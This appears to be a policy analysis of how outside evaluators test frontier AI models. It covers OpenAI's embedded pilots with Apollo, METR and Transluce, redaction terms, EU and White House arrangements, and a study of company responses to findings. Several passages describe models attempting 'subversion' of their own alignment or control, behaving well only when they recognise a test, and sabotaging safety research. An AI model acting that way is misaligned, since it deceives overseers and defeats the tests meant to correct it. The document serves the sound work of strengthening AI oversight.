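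| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, within the agreed access | Four claims beforehand, tests later | Apollo, then OpenAI | OpenAI, by requesting redactions | OpenAI decides |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI chose the tests that Transluce will review | Before Transluce arrives | OpenAI | OpenAI, by requesting redactions. Results on internal-only models stay private | A board committee gets the full findings |
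| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute revises them over time | The institute | Unclear | No binding action |
| US government testing centre | The centre | Unclear | The centre | The government | No binding action |
| MLCommons | Its working groups | Before testing | Whoever runs the hidden prompts | Unclear | A lower grade |
| EU code of practice | The company and the evaluators it appoints | No outside approval needed | The company and its evaluators | Mostly the company | The company must take it into account, and regulators can step in |

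In most rows, the developer does not pick the tests, which removes the simplest kind of cherry-picking. But a developer can still influence the outcome by limiting access, asking for cuts to the report, or not taking part.

METR's record shows that outside testing depends heavily on the companies' cooperation. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports since March 2023, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR takes no payment, but companies give it free access to their models. A company that disliked METR's tests could refuse early access, and METR would then have to wait for the public release.

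For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to product launches. This would give companies less control over when they are evaluated, because they could not wait for a model they expected to do well, although they could decline to take part in the next round.

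### What outsiders settled before starting work at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally.

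Apollo went furthest towards settling its questions in advance. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. Put more simply, they are:

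1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone could detect it.

Apollo Research had published nearly the same list on 1 October in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). It therefore chose its main questions before the pilot gave it access to OpenAI's records, though the two organisations had worked together before. Readers can also check the final reports against the list to see whether Apollo dropped a question.

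The second claim in the October list was that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion, but in the November list it was only that such tests do not bring out subversion. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would satisfy the November claim even if it behaved badly elsewhere.

Fixing a claim in advance also leaves many more choices open than fixing a test. To check the third claim, Apollo has to decide what counts as an attempt and which records to search. Suppose it reads 30,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempts. It could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 records contain one (3/30,000). If OpenAI had ten million such records, up to about 1,000 of them could contain an attempt. This limit assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt and that nobody had steered it towards harmless records. A panel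 could leave fewer choices open by approving the definition of an attempt and the sampling method before Apollo read any records.

Apollo's access may be too narrow to settle the claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying in December that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo could settle the first claim for part of one model and still know little about the rest.

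METR has more freedom over its methods than over its subject. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. It can also sample checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a separate METR assessment of its monitoring.

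That freedom suits a search for unknown problems, because nobody can write test items for a failure they haven't thought of. But it also gives METR the kind of choice that a panel is meant to take away from developers. Suppose METR looked for ten independent warning signs, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It would get at least one false alarm about 40% of the time in a model with none of the problems (1 − 0.95¹⁰). METR can deal with this by reporting every search, including those that found nothing, and by repeating any alarming result on new data.

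In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce staff will review some of the internal evaluations that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They can read many transcripts from earlier runs and apply some of their own tests. The review is an audit after the fact, because OpenAI has already chosen these evaluations and seen the results. It could still show whether OpenAI's tests tend to miss certain problems, which could inform a larger assessment that the two organizations intend to start in early 2027.

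OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It is not taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

Goodfire's pilot is less of a public check, because its researchers will analyse models' internal workings during training mainly to help OpenAI's staff make the models safer. Goodfire also plans to publish findings.

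Critics have focused on access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, but welcomes the pilots because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

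More access would help the evaluators find problems, but it would not settle the tests in advance.

### Redactions after the results are in

A company that cannot choose the tests may still be able to remove evidence from the report. The agreements differ in how they limit this.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affected its conclusions and what readers can no longer check.

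The rule for conversations with OpenAI's employees is stricter. Apollo can publish something important that an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate statement out of the report when an employee's word is the only evidence.

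Transluce's agreement gives its staff access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish results about such models. If released models did well and an internal one did badly, the public would read only about the released ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see them. Transluce can also complain to that committee about redactions.

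Such terms have already limited what one assessment of Anthropic could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

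METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. But they cannot check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's stated reason is believable, since a rival could learn from details of how the company speeds up its research. But evidence of fast progress is both commercially valuable and important for judging the danger, so a rule that protects trade secrets will tend to remove the evidence outsiders most need, even if the company doesn't want to hide bad news.

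Redactions have not always been so severe. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance and accurately marked. That review and the 2026 assessment covered different subjects, so the difference in redactions does not show that Anthropic has become more secretive in general.

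| | Anthropic and METR, November 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can cut | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the cuts | That there were cuts, and whether findings depended on them | How the cuts affect the conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
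| Special limits | None announced | Employees' statements need confirmation | No results on internal-only models |

The companies and evaluators could reduce the problem by agreeing before the work starts on which results will be public. For example, they might agree that the evaluator will publish an overall score for each set of tests and an estimate of the pace of progress, but keep details of training methods confidential. The company would then have to decide what counted as a trade secret before it knew whether the results were good or bad.

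### Contracts for testing before release

OpenAI's older contracts for testing models before release gave it more control. The excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require the company's approval before publication and treat any result from a "non-public" model as confidential. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the date the assessor wants to publish.

Suppose an outside team finds that a model can help plan a biological attack, and OpenAI responds by keeping the model for internal use. Because the model isn't public, the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release it. If the team had found nothing alarming and OpenAI had launched the model, the team could have published more easily. The published record could contain too many reassuring results, even if OpenAI never refused a request to publish. Keeping the model from the public may well be the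 right response, but OpenAI's staff could still be using it.

These excerpts are illustrative, and the terms seem to vary. Under one passage, researchers can publish results from the public version of a model without that approval. OpenAI also says payment never depends on the results, and several of its assessors have published reports.

Companies can also choose which outside findings to repeat in their own documents. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models) "where possible and relevant", which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

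In September 2026, OpenAI published its own list of four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that these include time for the company to fix findings before publication. Computer security researchers often give companies this time so that criminals cannot use a fault before someone repairs it. For an AI evaluation, the report should give the results from before and after the repair. With only the later results, readers would not learn how well the company's own testing had worked.

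### Cases that come closest to prior approval

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, included something close to outside review of a test plan. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous the models could become if someone trained them to be harmful. It asked outsiders to review its methods because few of them had the equipment to run the experiment themselves.

Over several weeks, the reviewers examined OpenAI's approach and sent recommendations. OpenAI changed its final training process in response. It recorded which suggestions it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others, which is more openness than registration requires.

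OpenAI's review exercise fell short of prior approval in two ways. The reviewers judged the plan after seeing records of the models' attempts at the tests, and OpenAI decided whether to adopt each recommendation. OpenAI could have turned the exercise into prior approval by sending the reviewers the plan before the first run and promising not to count results from any test they rejected.

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark tests how chatbots respond to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons fixes the official prompts before it grades a new model, keeping them hidden and publishing a separate set for practice. But the working groups that design the benchmark include people from AI companies, and a developer can leave its grade out of its advertising. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot, which used MLCommons prompts, and NIST's programme of tests on hidden data also fix the items before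 the model runs, but neither requires a separate body to approve them.

The UK AI Security Institute designs many of its own tests, so developers don't choose them, but it revises them over time. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a set of simulated research tasks that the institute has improved and expanded since its early results from November 2025. The work is part of a continuing collaboration with Anthropic. Revision is sensible in such a young field, but readers would need older models' scores on the expanded set to tell whether a newer model was safer.

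An evaluator that chooses its own tests can also decide that they are not good enough. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 after early testing in which the model often remarked that it was probably in a test. A panel's plan should let the evaluator say that an approved test turned out to be uninformative and withhold a verdict, because a developer could otherwise present a meaningless score as reassurance. The evaluator should still publish what it observed.

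Much less is known about testing by the US government. Its AI testing centre has stopped publishing reports on models, and the government has not published its August 2026 testing framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether the centre fixes its tests in advance or changes them after a first look at the model. The centre could publish its rules for choosing and approving tests without revealing any test items, so secrecy about dangerous subjects does not explain why the rules are unpublished.

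The EU code of practice is the only arrangement here linked to legal penalties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for large-scale risks, in addition to doing their own testing. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it cannot find a suitable evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision.

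The code therefore makes outside testing the norm, but it doesn't give outside evaluators a veto over the tests. The company appoints the evaluators and could pick ones whose usual tests suit its model. The company reports to the EU's AI Office, which could notice if important tests were missing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules for these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use that power to ask for a list of tests before the results exist, which would bring the European system closer to prior approval than any of the voluntary agreements.

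### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a safety accord with the White House. They were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord contained four commitments without dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in early December:

- By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
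- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. The deadlines also don't specify who chooses the auditors' tests, whether the auditors must settle them in advance, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Each company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

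Another difficulty is that the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to finish their own minimum standards. An auditor that starts on time may have no agreed standard to check against because the company is still writing it. A company that learned what the auditor was likely to find could then set the standard just low enough to pass. To prevent this, the company could publish the standard before the auditor sees any test results, or the six companies could let an outside body write one standard for all of them.

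The pledge may also require little new. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI describes its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If the government accepts that, a company could satisfy the accord with narrow, temporary access on terms it negotiated itself.

### What companies do after a bad finding

Even a well-chosen test achieves little if the company ignores the result. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, measured how often AI companies had publicly responded to outside evaluators' findings.

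Its authors (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler) collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models. The researchers then narrowed these down in two steps:

1. They kept 211 adverse findings that came from actual tests, concerned a model or developer they could identify, and might indicate a safety hazard under the leading developers' own safety policies.
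2. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had defined beforehand, which 179 findings met.

For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the outside finding. They found no such response for 154 (86.0%).

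The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on government policy, with binding action in only one case.

The 86.0% figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing. A company might fix a problem quietly, or announce the fix without mentioning who found the problem, and the study would count either as no response. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings, the share without any response would be 43%. The study concludes only that public evidence of consistent responses is limited. But a quiet fix does not help outsiders who want to know whether it worked.

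Even when an outside evaluator publicly disagrees with a company, it can be hard to tell what effect the disagreement had. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR later updated its review and made both versions available, with an account of the differences.

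A similar disagreement followed in the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing does not show that METR's review prompted the announcement.

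Both disagreements would have been easier to settle if Anthropic and METR had agreed beforehand what evidence would count as crossing the threshold. The Belfer study recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the repairs, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. A panel could also link each approved test to an action. For example, a score above 50% might require the company to add a named safeguard within 30 days and let the evaluator test it. The Belfer study did not examine such arrangements, so it is not evidence that they would work.

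### Whether anyone knows enough to fix the tests

Outside evaluators have won more access in the past few months than in the several years before. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) responds to the companies' promises by asking how to ensure that the results are useful. Its distinction between access and evidence applies well to the OpenAI pilots. Six people can spend four months with a company's training records and still produce weak evidence if they see only some of the records or decide what to look for after seeing them.

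Fixing tests in advance strengthens the evidence only if the tests are good. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" AI companies is premature. Companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether its training simply taught it to do well on such benchmarks.

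This is a serious objection to binding approval for tests of a model's intentions. A panel that approved today's best alignment tests could give them more authority than they deserve, and a developer could cite that approval if its model later failed a better test. The objection is weaker for tests of capabilities with clear right answers, such as finding a known fault in software. Reviewers know how to check those test items, and the main risk is that someone chooses items to get the result they want.

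Evaluators could start by fixing in advance the claims they will test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make explicit safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public reports. Apollo borrows many of these ideas from auditing in other high-risk industries and describes them as a minimal starting point. This would address Cotra's complaint that companies make few checkable claims, but evaluators would still lack settled methods. They would need room to try new ones, as long as they recorded which methods they had planned and which they added later.

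A claim written by the developer can also be too easy to satisfy. For example, "Our tests found no sign of sabotage" can be true simply because the tests were too weak to detect it. An outside body should therefore approve the wording of each claim and what evidence would refute it, even if it is too early to approve individual test items. This would take less work than reviewing hundreds of items, and it would suit the embedded pilots, where the evaluators can't know in advance what records they will find.

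### Reporting standards and compliance

Several standards now set out what an evaluation report should contain. They help readers notice selective reporting, but none requires an outsider to approve the tests.

| Standard | What it covers | What readers could learn about the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Reports on chemical and biological risks | What results would have refuted the conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance |
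| Evaluation Cards | Published scores for many models and benchmarks | Who reported each score and with what settings |
| Guidance from the international measurement network, July 2026 | The design and running of automated tests | Whether someone documented and approved the experiments before testing |
| AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum | The conditions under which outside evaluators work | What access the evaluators had and what limits the company set |

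AEF-1 is the standard most relevant to the embedded pilots. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. A reader could then compare those conditions with another evaluator's, even if the companies had redacted different parts of the reports. The standard would be more useful for detecting selective reporting if it also required evaluators to list which tests they planned, which they ran and which they reported.

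The limited measurements so far suggest that reporting is poor. In the Evaluation Cards collection, even entries from outside evaluators left out most of the settings needed to repeat a test. It is too early to say how many evaluators follow the July 2026 guidance.

Outside evaluators' poor record of reporting their settings suggests that independence alone does not ensure good evidence. They have less reason than developers to hide their settings, so the gaps probably come from haste, habit or confidentiality terms. A panel could address haste and habit by approving tests only after the evaluator has written down the settings and agreed to publish them. Confidentiality is harder to address because the company whose model is being tested must also agree, and it has most reason to do so before it sees any results.
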